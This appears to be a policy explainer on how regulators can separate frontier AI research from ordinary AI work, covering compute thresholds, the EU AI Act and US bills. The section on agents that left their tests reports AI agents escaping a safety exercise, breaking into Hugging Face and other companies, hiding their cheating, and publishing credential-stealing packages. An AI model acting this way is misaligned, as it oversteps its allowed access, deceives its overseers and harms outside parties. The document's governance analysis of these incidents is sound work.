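# Telling frontier AI research apart from ordinary AI work: tests a regulator can use

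## The kinds of AI work and why a regulator must tell them apart

Frontier AI research is work that makes the most capable general-purpose AI models more capable, or makes the same ability cheaper to produce. It is a small part of what people do with AI. Most firms that work with AI use existing models in their own products, and others build the chips, data centres and software that models run on. Legislators, treaty drafters and export-control officials increasingly want rules that cover frontier research but not other AI work. They need a test for deciding whether such a rule applies to a given company, model or research project.

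*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, describes a separate category for frontier models as one of the few concrete proposals on which industry and government have mostly agreed. Supporters argue that the most advanced models have abilities that nobody can readily predict before building them, and that some of those abilities may be dangerous. But if a law used the phrase "frontier model" without defining it, cautious companies would take on duties that the law never gave them, and others would break it without knowing.

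### How a general-purpose model is made

A general-purpose model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that the developer adjusts during training until the model performs well. In pre-training, the developer runs an enormous body of text, and often code and images, through the model and adjusts the parameters so that it gets a little better at predicting the next token (a fragment of text). The result is a foundation model, which takes a great deal of data and computing power to make and can serve many different applications.

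Developers usually train a model further after pre-training. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as well-written answers to customers' questions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Distillation trains a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one, which passes on much of the ability at lower cost. Inference is running the finished model to respond to a request, and a developer can get better results at this stage by using more computing power on each answer. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that reinforcement learning and extra computing at inference have both become more important relative to pre-training, so the amount of computing used in pre-training alone has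 become a poorer guide to what a model can do.

That count is in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per parameter per token. A model with 70 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Inference takes roughly two operations per parameter per token, so a 1,000-token answer from the same model takes about 1.4 × 10^14 FLOP. The training run therefore uses as much computing as about 45 billion such answers, which a service with a billion users would produce after 45 questions from each user.

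Before a large run, researchers train many small models that differ in one respect, such as the mix of data or the design of the network, measure how performance improves with size, and extrapolate. By the same rule of thumb, training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, about one fifty-thousandth of the large run above. Researchers make much of their progress in these small runs and then apply what they learned in the large one, so a regulator who watches only large runs will learn of the research late.

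### Three kinds of work

General-capability R&D aims to make general-purpose models able to do more, or to make that ability cheaper to produce. For example, a team might devise a reinforcement-learning method to improve its next model's reasoning across subjects such as chemistry, contract law and programming. Applied work uses or adapts existing AI for a particular product, sector or task. A software firm might fine-tune a model on discharge letters so that hospital doctors can draft them faster. Infrastructure work builds and runs the facilities and software that both depend on, such as data centres and the programs that assign jobs to their chips.

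Sorting AI work into kinds is harder inside a real company than in plain examples. A large cloud provider may rent out chips, sell an office assistant and train its own foundation models, all from one research budget. Even a single team's work can fall into more than one kind. An engineer who makes a model run twice as fast for customers has often made the next training run cheaper too, and making ability cheaper is half of the definition of general-capability R&D. A group that builds a coding assistant collects the requests the assistant fails on, which make good exercises for the next round of reinforcement learning. The same chips can train a model one week and answer customers' questions the next, so an electricity meter can show that they are busy but little about which work they are doing.

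Brundage and colleagues, who want independent auditors to examine AI companies, distinguish developers from deployers. They count a company as a developer if it trains frontier models from scratch or significantly extends what a model can do, either through further training or through major new features such as the use of software tools. A company is not a developer if it only builds somebody else's model into its product, or only hosts a service on which customers do their own fine-tuning. This division seems sensible, but it depends heavily on the word "significantly", and the hospital software firm would want to know whether a very good fine-tuned model qualifies.

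Regulators also have a practical reason to treat infrastructure separately. Toner and Fist, two policy researchers who ran workshops on defining and regulating frontier AI, worried that heavy duties on computing providers would push developers towards scattered or less advanced chips, where supervision is much harder. They suggested light duties instead, such as identity checks on customers who use very large amounts of computing power.

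### What matters and what can be measured

The regulator wants to know whether a piece of work will make general-purpose AI more capable. Nobody can measure that directly, so the regulator has to use a proxy, something measurable that stands in for it.

The clearest official treatment of the problem is the scoping chapter of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Gavin Newsom requested in September 2024. In that chapter, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) define a threshold as a simple rule under which anyone who exceeds a set value of some quantity gets more scrutiny. They distinguish four kinds of threshold by what the quantity describes, and give a precedent for each from another field of law.

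| What the threshold looks at | Example for AI | Precedent | When the answer is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | US workplace-injury rules partly exempt businesses with at most 10 employees | At any time |
| The cost of development | Training compute | US clean-air permits for plants that emit 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year, depending on the type of plant | As an estimate, before training |
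| The model | Score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities | US limit of 100 parts per million of lead in children's products | After training |
| The impact | Number of commercial users | EU duties for online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users | After release |

Bommasani and colleagues call all thresholds "imperfect proxies". Risk mostly rises gradually, whereas a threshold draws a line at one point, and setting a number leads people to focus on what they can count. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* adds that training compute is a proxy for a proxy, since compute stands in for capability and capability stands in for risk. A rule about research needs one more proxy, because research comes before the model and the training run has to stand in for the work that led up to it. A laboratory could spend a year improving its methods in small experiments without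 starting a training run that anyone would notice.

The California Report on Frontier AI Policy advises policymakers to start from the purpose of the rule. If the aim is to shelter start-ups, head count or revenue may work as the threshold. The report suggests test results for rules against misuse of dangerous abilities, and measures of impact for rules against large-scale disruption. It deals with rules for models and their developers rather than for research, but the advice carries over well enough. Its four kinds of threshold may not be enough for research, though, because none of them depends on what a piece of research is about or what it would achieve. A test that does depend on this is a content test, which has difficulties of its own.

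### Five qualities of a good test

A good test is measurable, knowable in advance, tied to the risk, hard to game and easy to update. Most of these criteria follow from considerations that Bommasani and colleagues raise.

A test is measurable if two people applying it to the same facts reach the same answer. Training compute meets this standard well, but general ability is harder to measure because developers assess it with benchmarks (standard sets of tasks or questions), and benchmarks that capture a general-purpose model's abilities are notoriously hard to make.

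A duty that applies during development cannot depend on a fact known only afterwards. A developer estimates compute when it budgets for a training run, but learns the model's scores only after training ends. The problem is harder for research, because its results are by definition unknown at the start.

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI by capability rather than by computing power or research spending, because capability is more closely tied to harm. They concede that cruder proxies are often easier to administer and more predictable for companies. Generally, tests more closely tied to risk tend to produce later and less exact results.

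Gaming a rule means arranging or describing work so that it falls outside the rule without changing what the rule is meant to address. Toner and Fist give the example of American banks, which must report transactions above $10,000, so some customers split large payments into smaller ones. Evasion is simpler when companies decide for themselves whether a rule applies to them. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI rule in New York that left this decision to companies, and companies widely concluded that it did not apply. A test is harder to game if an outsider can check the answer.

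Export controls on supercomputers illustrate why a regulator's rules should be easy to update. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of computers that exceeded a set number of operations per second. Ordinary commercial machines soon passed that number, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. Eventually the unit of measurement became useless, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*. Bommasani and colleagues therefore advise that a regulator should be able to replace the metric as well as the number.

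### Catching too much and catching too little

Every test catches some work that the rule should leave alone (over-inclusion), such as the hospital's letter-writing tool, and misses some work that the rule should cover (under-inclusion), such as a decisive small experiment.

California's legislature dealt with both under-inclusion and over-inclusion within a few months in 2024, while debating SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest models. The May version covered any model that exceeded a compute threshold or could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one that did. The second test guarded against under-inclusion, because better methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute. The final version dropped that test and covered only models that exceeded the compute threshold and also cost more than $100 million to train. The cost requirement guarded against over-inclusion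 as computing becomes cheaper and ordinary firms can afford more of it. With these changes, the bill's reach would probably have shrunk over time instead of growing. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill.

Because frontier work is rare, it is hard to avoid flagging a lot of ordinary work along with it. Suppose a country has 1,000 AI projects, of which 20 are general-capability R&D. A fairly good test catches 18 of the 20 and wrongly flags only 5% of the others, or 49 projects. Nearly three quarters of the regulator's list of 67 is then ordinary work. These numbers are invented, but the same problem arises with any rare category, which is why many proposals have two stages. Toner and Fist describe two designs. One starts with a narrow definition and uses extra criteria to bring in more models, while the other starts with a broad definition and lets companies exempt themselves by showing that they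 behave responsibly. Brundage and colleagues mention a third, in which expert officials grant exemptions quickly. All three need someone competent to look at individual cases.

### What "frontier" means

Even the meaning of "frontier" is unsettled. Toner and Fist write that it can refer to models at the cutting edge, a group that changes as the field advances, or to every model above some level of risk, a group that only grows. They prefer the first meaning.

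The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, does too. Its definition, as Brundage and colleagues quote it, covers general-purpose models that outperform, on ordinary benchmarks or tests of high-risk abilities, all models that have been in wide use for at least 12 months. Brundage and colleagues' own definition covers general-purpose models and systems "no more than a year behind the state-of-the-art" on a broad set of general benchmarks. The main difference, in their view, is the word "systems", which covers the software around a model as well as the model.

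Another difference, which may matter more for research, is how unreleased models are treated. The Forum compares a model only with those already in wide use, so a model that a laboratory keeps to itself doesn't affect whether others qualify. The phrase "state-of-the-art" leaves open whether an unreleased model counts. If it does, one laboratory's unreleased model can push its rivals' models out of the category without the rivals knowing.

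Under both definitions, a model can lose its frontier status as newer models surpass it. Bommasani and colleagues, who use "frontier" for the most capable foundation models, listed eight examples as of March 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1. All eight have since fallen more than a year behind, though their risks may not have changed. Brundage and colleagues also note that if progress slows, very few systems remain in scope, because last year's best systems are close to this year's.

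Statutes and orders add their own labels. President Biden's 2023 order, since rescinded, used the term "dual-use foundation models", and the EU's AI Act uses "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The American order of June 2026, described in Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, uses "covered frontier models". Several readers who commented on the California draft wrote that they could not tell such terms apart.

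The largest change in terminology came on 29 September 2026, when President Donald Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an order directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* that existing statutes, regulations and contracts stay as they are, and that the new term has the same scope as the old statutory one, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that people set. This definition includes spam filters. The order also asks the president's science adviser to propose a new legal definition, within 60 days according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

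In the industry, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, which would make it the narrowest category of AI, but federal usage has made it the widest. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both "superintelligence" and "artificial intelligence" on the websites of the State Department and the Department of Energy. California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Giella also reported that in early December Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence, meaning the hypothetical kind. Under the executive branch's definition, the ban would also cover spam filters.

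## What the line triggers, and when research is exempt

Judging a definition of frontier research requires knowing what happens to those it covers. A badly drawn line does little harm if the firms it wrongly covers only have to publish a document, but the mistake is serious if their staff can go to prison. Timing also matters, because some rules apply from the first day of training and others only when a company releases a model.

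### Which mistake costs more

Suppose an official thinks a project has probability p of being general-capability R&D. Including an ordinary project by mistake does harm C, and leaving out a general-capability project does harm M. The expected harm is (1 − p) × C if the official includes the project and p × M if the official leaves it out, so the official should include it if p is greater than C / (C + M).

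Suppose a duty to publish costs an ordinary firm $50,000, and missing a real frontier project costs the public $5 million in lost warning (M). The official should then include any project with more than about a 1% chance of being frontier research. If the rule instead imposed a pause that cost the ordinary firm $20 million, the bar would rise to 80% with the same M. But M should rise too, because a pause can prevent harm that a document can't. With M at $1 billion, the bar for a pause falls to about 2%. These figures are only illustrative, but much of the argument over severe rules is about how large M is.

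The table lists five consequences from mildest to most severe. The last column is a judgment.

| Consequence | Example | Error that costs more |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework | California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act | Under-inclusion |
| Independent audit | Illinois's SB 315 | Under-inclusion, as long as there are enough auditors |
| Licence | The charter in the Sanders-Casar bill | Over-inclusion, if the regulator is slow |
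| Pause | The same bill's halt to advanced AI | Over-inclusion, unless the danger is catastrophic |
| Criminal ban | The same bill's ban on superintelligence | Over-inclusion, if lighter duties cover the work nearby |

A safety framework is a document in which a developer sets out the severe risks of its models and what it does about them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes. Under all nine, developers are expected to write such a framework, publish it (often with parts blacked out), assess risks and reduce them. The leading companies already do much of this, so a firm that the law includes by mistake loses little more than some staff time. SB 53 and the final RAISE Act cover only developers with models above 10^26 FLOP and yearly revenue of at least $500 million, but a duty this light could reasonably apply to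 more developers.

Audits burden developers more, because outsiders need access to unreleased models and company secrets. Legislators in California and New York wrote mandatory outside evaluation into their bills and later removed it, while Illinois kept it. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show they comply with the AI Act, also calls for outside evaluation. But CSIS notes that a developer may skip it if the model is similar to one already considered safe, or if the developer can't find qualified evaluators. If evaluators are that scarce, unnecessary audits leave fewer of them for the laboratories that need auditing.

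Under a licensing rule, a company must wait for an official's approval. An ordinary firm can apply and get a licence, so flagging its work by mistake mainly causes delay. In the earlier example of a regulator with 67 flagged projects, 49 would be held up for permission they should never have needed. A pause is harsher because a company can't apply to have its project released.

A criminal ban exposes individuals to prosecution, so careful engineers will also avoid some lawful work that comes close to what it prohibits. American courts can strike down a criminal statute that is too vague for ordinary people to follow. A ban therefore needs a narrow and clear definition. A legislature can make it narrow if an audit or licence duty covers the work just outside it, because that work will then still get some scrutiny.

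### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that combines a ban, a pause and a licence. They had announced it three weeks earlier, and its definition of superintelligence seems to have changed in between.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, gives a two-part definition. One part covers a system whose abilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The other covers a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the human comparison in the bill itself covers a system that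 beats people in most domains or tasks.

The difference between matching and beating people is large. A model that did as well as professionals in law, medicine and programming might meet the summary's wording, but it would meet the later wording only if it outdid people at most things. The summary doesn't specify whether the comparison is with an average person or an expert. Evaluators can't test for disempowerment itself, only for abilities that might contribute to it.

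Both parts also describe a finished system, so a developer might learn that it had built something illegal only after building it. The bill's "superintelligence precursor characteristics" look like an attempt to deal with this. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), they include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

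Accounts differ on what happens to systems with these characteristics. Roll Call reports that Casar highlighted a ban on them, whereas Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. A ban would probably cover models that already exist. The sponsors' announcement cited an attack in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) escaped a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), the agents tried to hide their cheating.

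Stan reports that the pause would apply to "advanced" AI, which the bill's section-by-section summary defines as systems trained with 10^25 operations or more. It would take effect immediately and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had hired all its staff and issued its rules. From then on, developers and sellers of advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Companies would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment.

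This threshold is ten times lower than the one in SB 53, although the consequence is far heavier. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed three models above 10^26 FLOP and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26, by CSIS's count. A line at 10^25 therefore took in about eighteen known models instead of three. The 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, at 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, would fall just below the line, but would cross it if its developer used 24 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion. (How to count the operations is a problem of its own.)

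Violators could get up to 20 years in prison "in some cases", according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). Companies would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, which usually means forced dissolution. Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, objected on the day of the announcement. Its president, Daniel Castro, argued that AI's benefits are already tangible while many of the worst risks remain speculative (ITIF, 2026). He wanted safety research to proceed alongside the development of more capable systems, and warned that China would not stop just because the United States did. The Alliance for Secure AI, which takes the risks of superintelligence seriously, didn't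 endorse the ban either. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, praised the sponsors for pushing Congress to act but called for "a more measured approach".

Casar answered that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. He is right about most applied work, since a spam filter or a small diagnostic model takes far fewer than 10^25 operations. The hospital software firm might still have a problem if it fine-tunes somebody else's very large model, because that could count as work on an advanced system. Castro's complaint was about future advances in AI, which the pause is meant to stop.

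The objection about China is that an American pause would cover too little, because it would miss foreign laboratories. The sponsors respond by making a worldwide ban the aim of US policy, pursued through international agreements and export controls. That may work eventually, but the domestic pause would start first. Whether this is an acceptable drawback depends mostly on how likely a catastrophe is, and the two sides disagree widely about that.

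### Training, internal use and release

A rule can start to apply when a developer begins training a model, first uses it internally, or releases it. Release is the easiest to observe. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in September 2025, uses that trigger. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) explains that developers would have to give information about their systems to a Department of Energy programme before deployment. Legisletter's *S. 2938* puts the fine for deploying an advanced system without complying at no less than $1 million a day.

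A release trigger appeals to companies and universities because it doesn't cover research. But if "deploy" has its ordinary meaning, a laboratory could use a powerful model internally for a year, perhaps to help build the next one, without having any obligations to the government. An internal-use trigger would cover this case, although outsiders can't easily see when internal use begins.

The start of training is earlier still. The European Commission told Soares that developers' duties run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement" (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026). Even duties that start then don't cover the small experiments that come before a large run. The development plans in the Sanders-Casar bill might reveal some of these experiments, depending on how much a company had to include.

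### What the EU exempts

Three provisions of the EU's AI Act exempt research. Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service, except testing in real-world conditions. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model leaves out models "used for research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market, as quoted in Lenhart, Adams and colleagues' collection of AI definitions for Aspen Digital.

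The exemption in Article 2(6) depends on a model's purpose. A university model that exists only to study how networks learn grammar would qualify. A company's internal model probably would not if it also helped to build products, but the company describes the purpose itself and could misdescribe it to qualify.

Article 2(8) and the definition depend on timing, so a model can be outside the rules before its release and inside them afterwards, with the same abilities. Because general-capability R&D happens mostly before release, the Act, read literally, exempts most of the work that a rule on frontier research would target. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels whom Soares interviewed, calls the Act "product legislation", built around the moment when something enters the market.

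According to the Act's preamble, a developer's duties also don't apply to its own model if it uses the model for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. It is unclear whether using a model to write code for the developer's next commercial model is "essential" in this sense.

### The dispute over agents that left their tests

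In 2026 several companies' agents entered outside systems during tests. The attack on Hugging Face happened in July. An Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations, and Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies. Whether the AI Act applies to such events depends on what its research exemptions cover.

The exception for real-world testing fits this case badly. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment, to gather data and check that the system meets the rules. An agent that breaks out of a simulation is acting outside it, but nobody planned a real-world trial, and attacking Hugging Face was not the system's intended purpose.

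The Commission's claim that duties run from the start of pre-training needs another way around Article 2(8). *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI, describes one. Some legal authors hold that the duties bind a developer throughout development if it plans to sell the model in the EU, and that the regulator only has to wait until launch to enforce them. This argument doesn't cover a model that its developer never plans to sell.

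The Hugging Face case involved both kinds. The main attacker was IM1, an internal OpenAI model that the company said was "not intended for public release". Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI released Sol on 9 July, after the incident had begun but before the agents compromised Hugging Face's systems. LawAI argues that Sol brought the incident within the Act, and that a report then had to cover every model with a significant role, including IM1. On this view, IM1 alone could not have triggered the duty to report.

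LawAI also rejects the idea that the incident falls outside the Act because the models were under test. The Act requires adversarial testing, in which evaluators try to make a model misbehave, so it would be odd if the results were outside the regulator's remit.

Another obstacle, unrelated to research, is the Act's definition of the "serious incidents" that developers must report. It covers death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. "Property" there seems to mean physical things, and the hack damaged none. The Commission's guidelines, which don't bind the courts, add serious cybersecurity breaches. They also mention a model copying itself out of a secure environment, so the model can apparently be the attacker as well as the target.

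The argument about Sol is persuasive, but it depends on a lucky release date. If only IM1 had been involved, the case for a duty to report would have been much weaker. In May, OpenAI's agents uploaded hundreds of packages to RubyGems, a public registry of software for the Ruby programming language, and some of the packages tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI didn't report this to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. Soares writes that Brussels has acknowledged that the Act required a report, while LawAI suggests that legal uncertainty may partly explain why OpenAI didn't make one.

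The AI Office has had enforcement powers since 2 August. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents, but the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report described in The Next Web's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The requests cover security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission could open formal investigations that month, with possible fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

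The office can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but that does little about a model that was never on sale. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can say it has shut one model down and is using another. He would like regulators to spell out what they can require, such as cutting off internet access until a developer has fixed a safety problem. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the office has sufficient legal powers but lacks resources and political backing. He may be right about released models, but settling the question for purely internal ones will probably take a court ruling or an amendment.

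### Universities and internal models in American bills

Early versions of New York's RAISE Act did not count accredited colleges and universities as large developers to the extent that they were doing academic research. This exempted a type of institution, whereas the EU exempts a purpose and a stage of development. A company gained nothing by calling its work research, and an inspector could check a university's accreditation in minutes. The exemption probably mattered little, since the main category in those versions covered models that cost at least $100 million in computing, far more than universities normally spend. It would matter much more under a rule with a low threshold, and companies would have a reason to move sensitive projects to universities.

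California's SB 53 covers some internal use of AI models. Large frontier developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from that use. But as LawAI points out, a developer only has to submit the assessments it chooses to make, so a developer that examines the risks less closely has less to report.

The law's incident rules have similar gaps. Theft of a model's parameters or loss of control over a model counts as an incident only if it causes death or injury. The rules also cover only models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and it is unclear from public information whether the internal model behind the Hugging Face attack was trained with that much compute.

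In September Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes to the reporting rules. LawAI proposes attaching the duty to the developer instead of the model, so that a frontier developer would report incidents with any of its foundation models, "whether released, internal, or still in training". It would have to report a model that carried out an autonomous cyberattack or escaped the developer's controls, even if nobody was harmed. The trigger would be very broad, but it would only require a report, so developers could continue their research without a licence.

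## Drawing the line by training compute

Most laws that define frontier models do so by training compute. The rule of thumb for counting compute oversimplifies the task, and a threshold that was suitable in 2023 may be a poor fit by 2026.

### Counting the operations

Training compute is about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Of the six operations per parameter per token, two (a multiplication and an addition) are used to run the token through the model. The other four are used to work backwards through the network and calculate how each parameter should change.

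Pre-training a model with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13), or 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is almost ten times the EU's threshold of 10^25 and 4% below the 10^26 threshold that American states use.

Training after pre-training adds to the total. If reinforcement learning takes another 10%, the total rises to about 1.06 × 10^26 and the model also crosses the American line. An extra 4.2% would be enough to cross it.

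When a model is this close to the threshold, which side it falls on can depend on what the developer counts. In reinforcement learning, generating an attempt takes two operations per parameter per token, and training on it takes six. Suppose the model generates 2.4 trillion tokens and trains on half of them. Generation takes 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP and training takes 2.9 × 10^24. Counting both brings the model's total to 1.008 × 10^26 FLOP, just over the threshold, while counting only the training brings it to 9.89 × 10^25, just under.

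The choice of N, the parameter count, matters even more. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any given token, so N should include only those. DeepSeek's V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The right estimate is therefore 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 671 billion would give 6 × 10^25 and wrongly place the model above the EU's line.

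An inspector can check the result by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, the chips' top speed and the share of that speed they reach. If each chip can do 10^15 operations per second and reaches 40% of that, 30,000 chips take about 93 days to do 9.6 × 10^25 operations. A developer who reported a tenth of that figure would have trouble accounting for about 83 days of the running time.

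### Where the rules draw the line

The 10^26 threshold first appeared in President Biden's 2023 executive order, when no model on the market had crossed it. Neither this threshold nor the EU's has a strong technical basis, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026). Three states have nevertheless enacted frontier AI laws (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026), and all three use 10^26.

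| Rule | Line | What counts | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models (Commission guidelines, 2025) | Above 10^23 | All training compute | The model can generate language, images or video |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Above 10^25 | All computing meant to improve the model before release, including making synthetic data | The developer may rebut the presumption |
| EU AI Act, modified models (same guidelines) | More than one third of the original model's training compute | Only the computing used for the modification | None |
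| California's SB 53 | Above 10^26 | The original run plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes | Stricter duties above $500 million in revenue |
| New York's RAISE Act, since March 2026 | Above 10^26 | As in California | As in California |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Above 10^26 | As in California | As in California |
| S. 2938, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Above 10^26 | Computing used to train the system | None on company size |

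In March 2026 New York's legislature adopted California's language, dropping New York's own $100 million cost floor and its clause covering distilled models. In Congress, the bipartisan draft of the Great American AI Act uses the same compute threshold, but Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft adds a revenue condition even for ordinary "frontier developers". The pause in the Sanders-Casar bill starts at 10^25 operations.

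The wording of these laws matters as much as the compute threshold. Synthetic data, for example, is text that a model writes for use in training. If the 400-billion-parameter model wrote 10 trillion tokens of it, that would take 8 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the compute left under the American threshold. The EU would count this compute. California's definition, which Counsel Stack prints in full, doesn't mention synthetic data, so a developer could argue that the compute counts or that it doesn't.

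The same text makes someone a frontier developer as soon as they have "initiated the training" of a model for which they intend to use enough computing, so a California developer can't wait for the run to finish before working out its duties. The developer also has to be the one that used the computing, which should protect a company that only fine-tunes somebody else's very large model. The law is less clear about a company that takes a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and adds 2 × 10^25, because the finished model is over the line but neither company did all of the training.

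In Europe the one-third rule covers such cases. The hospital software firm clearly falls below the limit. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on a million discharge letters of 1,000 tokens each takes 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP, about one five-thousandth of what would make the firm responsible for the model. The rule gives odd results for the largest models, though. If a model took 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, the limit is 3.2 × 10^25, so a company could use twice the EU's systemic-risk threshold to improve another developer's model and still not count as its provider under this test.

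The EU's line is less rigid than the American ones because developers have a right to rebut. A developer above 10^25 is freed from the extra duties if it can show that its model is less capable than the most advanced models. The American rules have no such option, but their lines are ten times higher.

### The case for compute

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that training compute is currently the most suitable metric for identifying general-purpose models that deserve oversight. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable and therefore more dangerous. Developers can measure compute early, and outsiders can verify it, at least in principle. Heim and Koessler want a compute threshold to serve only as a first filter. Crossing it would trigger a notification or an evaluation, and the evaluation results would determine which safety measures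 the developer has to take.

A compute threshold also spares small firms, because compute is expensive. At $2 an hour for each chip in the earlier example, 10^26 operations cost about $139 million and 10^25 cost about $14 million. But 10^23 operations, the EU's lowest threshold, cost about $139,000, which a university department might be able to afford. That threshold can therefore cover much smaller developers, although it also carries lighter duties.

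Support for using training compute as a filter is fairly broad. LawAI recommends pairing compute with other tools. According to Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026), Pistillo and colleagues regard thresholds as a practical tool that needs to be combined with capability evaluations and monitoring after release. The sharpest critic in Ansari's survey is Sara Hooker, who argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable and that more compute doesn't always mean more risk.

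Outsiders often can't determine a model's training compute precisely. Epoch AI tried to list every publicly disclosed model above 10^25, and in mid-2025 its list had 33 entries. Only nine of the estimates were high-precision, and ten were speculative. Epoch AI named another 22 models that it believed were below the line but couldn't rule out. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the plausible range was 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26, which covers nearly the whole distance between the EU's line and California's.

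When a developer published too little information, Epoch often estimated training compute from benchmark scores. It tested this method by hiding the known compute of one model at a time and estimating it from the others. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, but the estimate from its scores was 1.5 × 10^25, so a regulator who relied on that estimate would have wrongly placed the model above the EU's threshold.

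Training compute is therefore easy for the developer to measure but hard for anyone else. A regulator with the developer's logs could do the hardware calculation, but one with only the finished model and its test scores will often be guessing.

### How many models a fixed line catches

A compute threshold is useful only if most models fall below it. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects how many notable models will exceed 10^26 FLOP, where "notable" means state of the art, widely used, highly cited or otherwise important. It projects the size of the largest training run from trends in investment, chip prices and training time, then estimates the size of the others from how they compared with the largest in past years. Models that share a training run count once, so DeepSeek's V3 and the R1 model built on it are a single entry.

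| Scenario | Models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative: investment levels off | About 10 | 61 |
| Median: past trends continue | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive: investment booms and spreads | About 80 | 528 |

The EU's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations covers more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a 2025 forecast from the Centre for the Governance of AI, projects that between 103 and 306 models will exceed it by the end of 2028.

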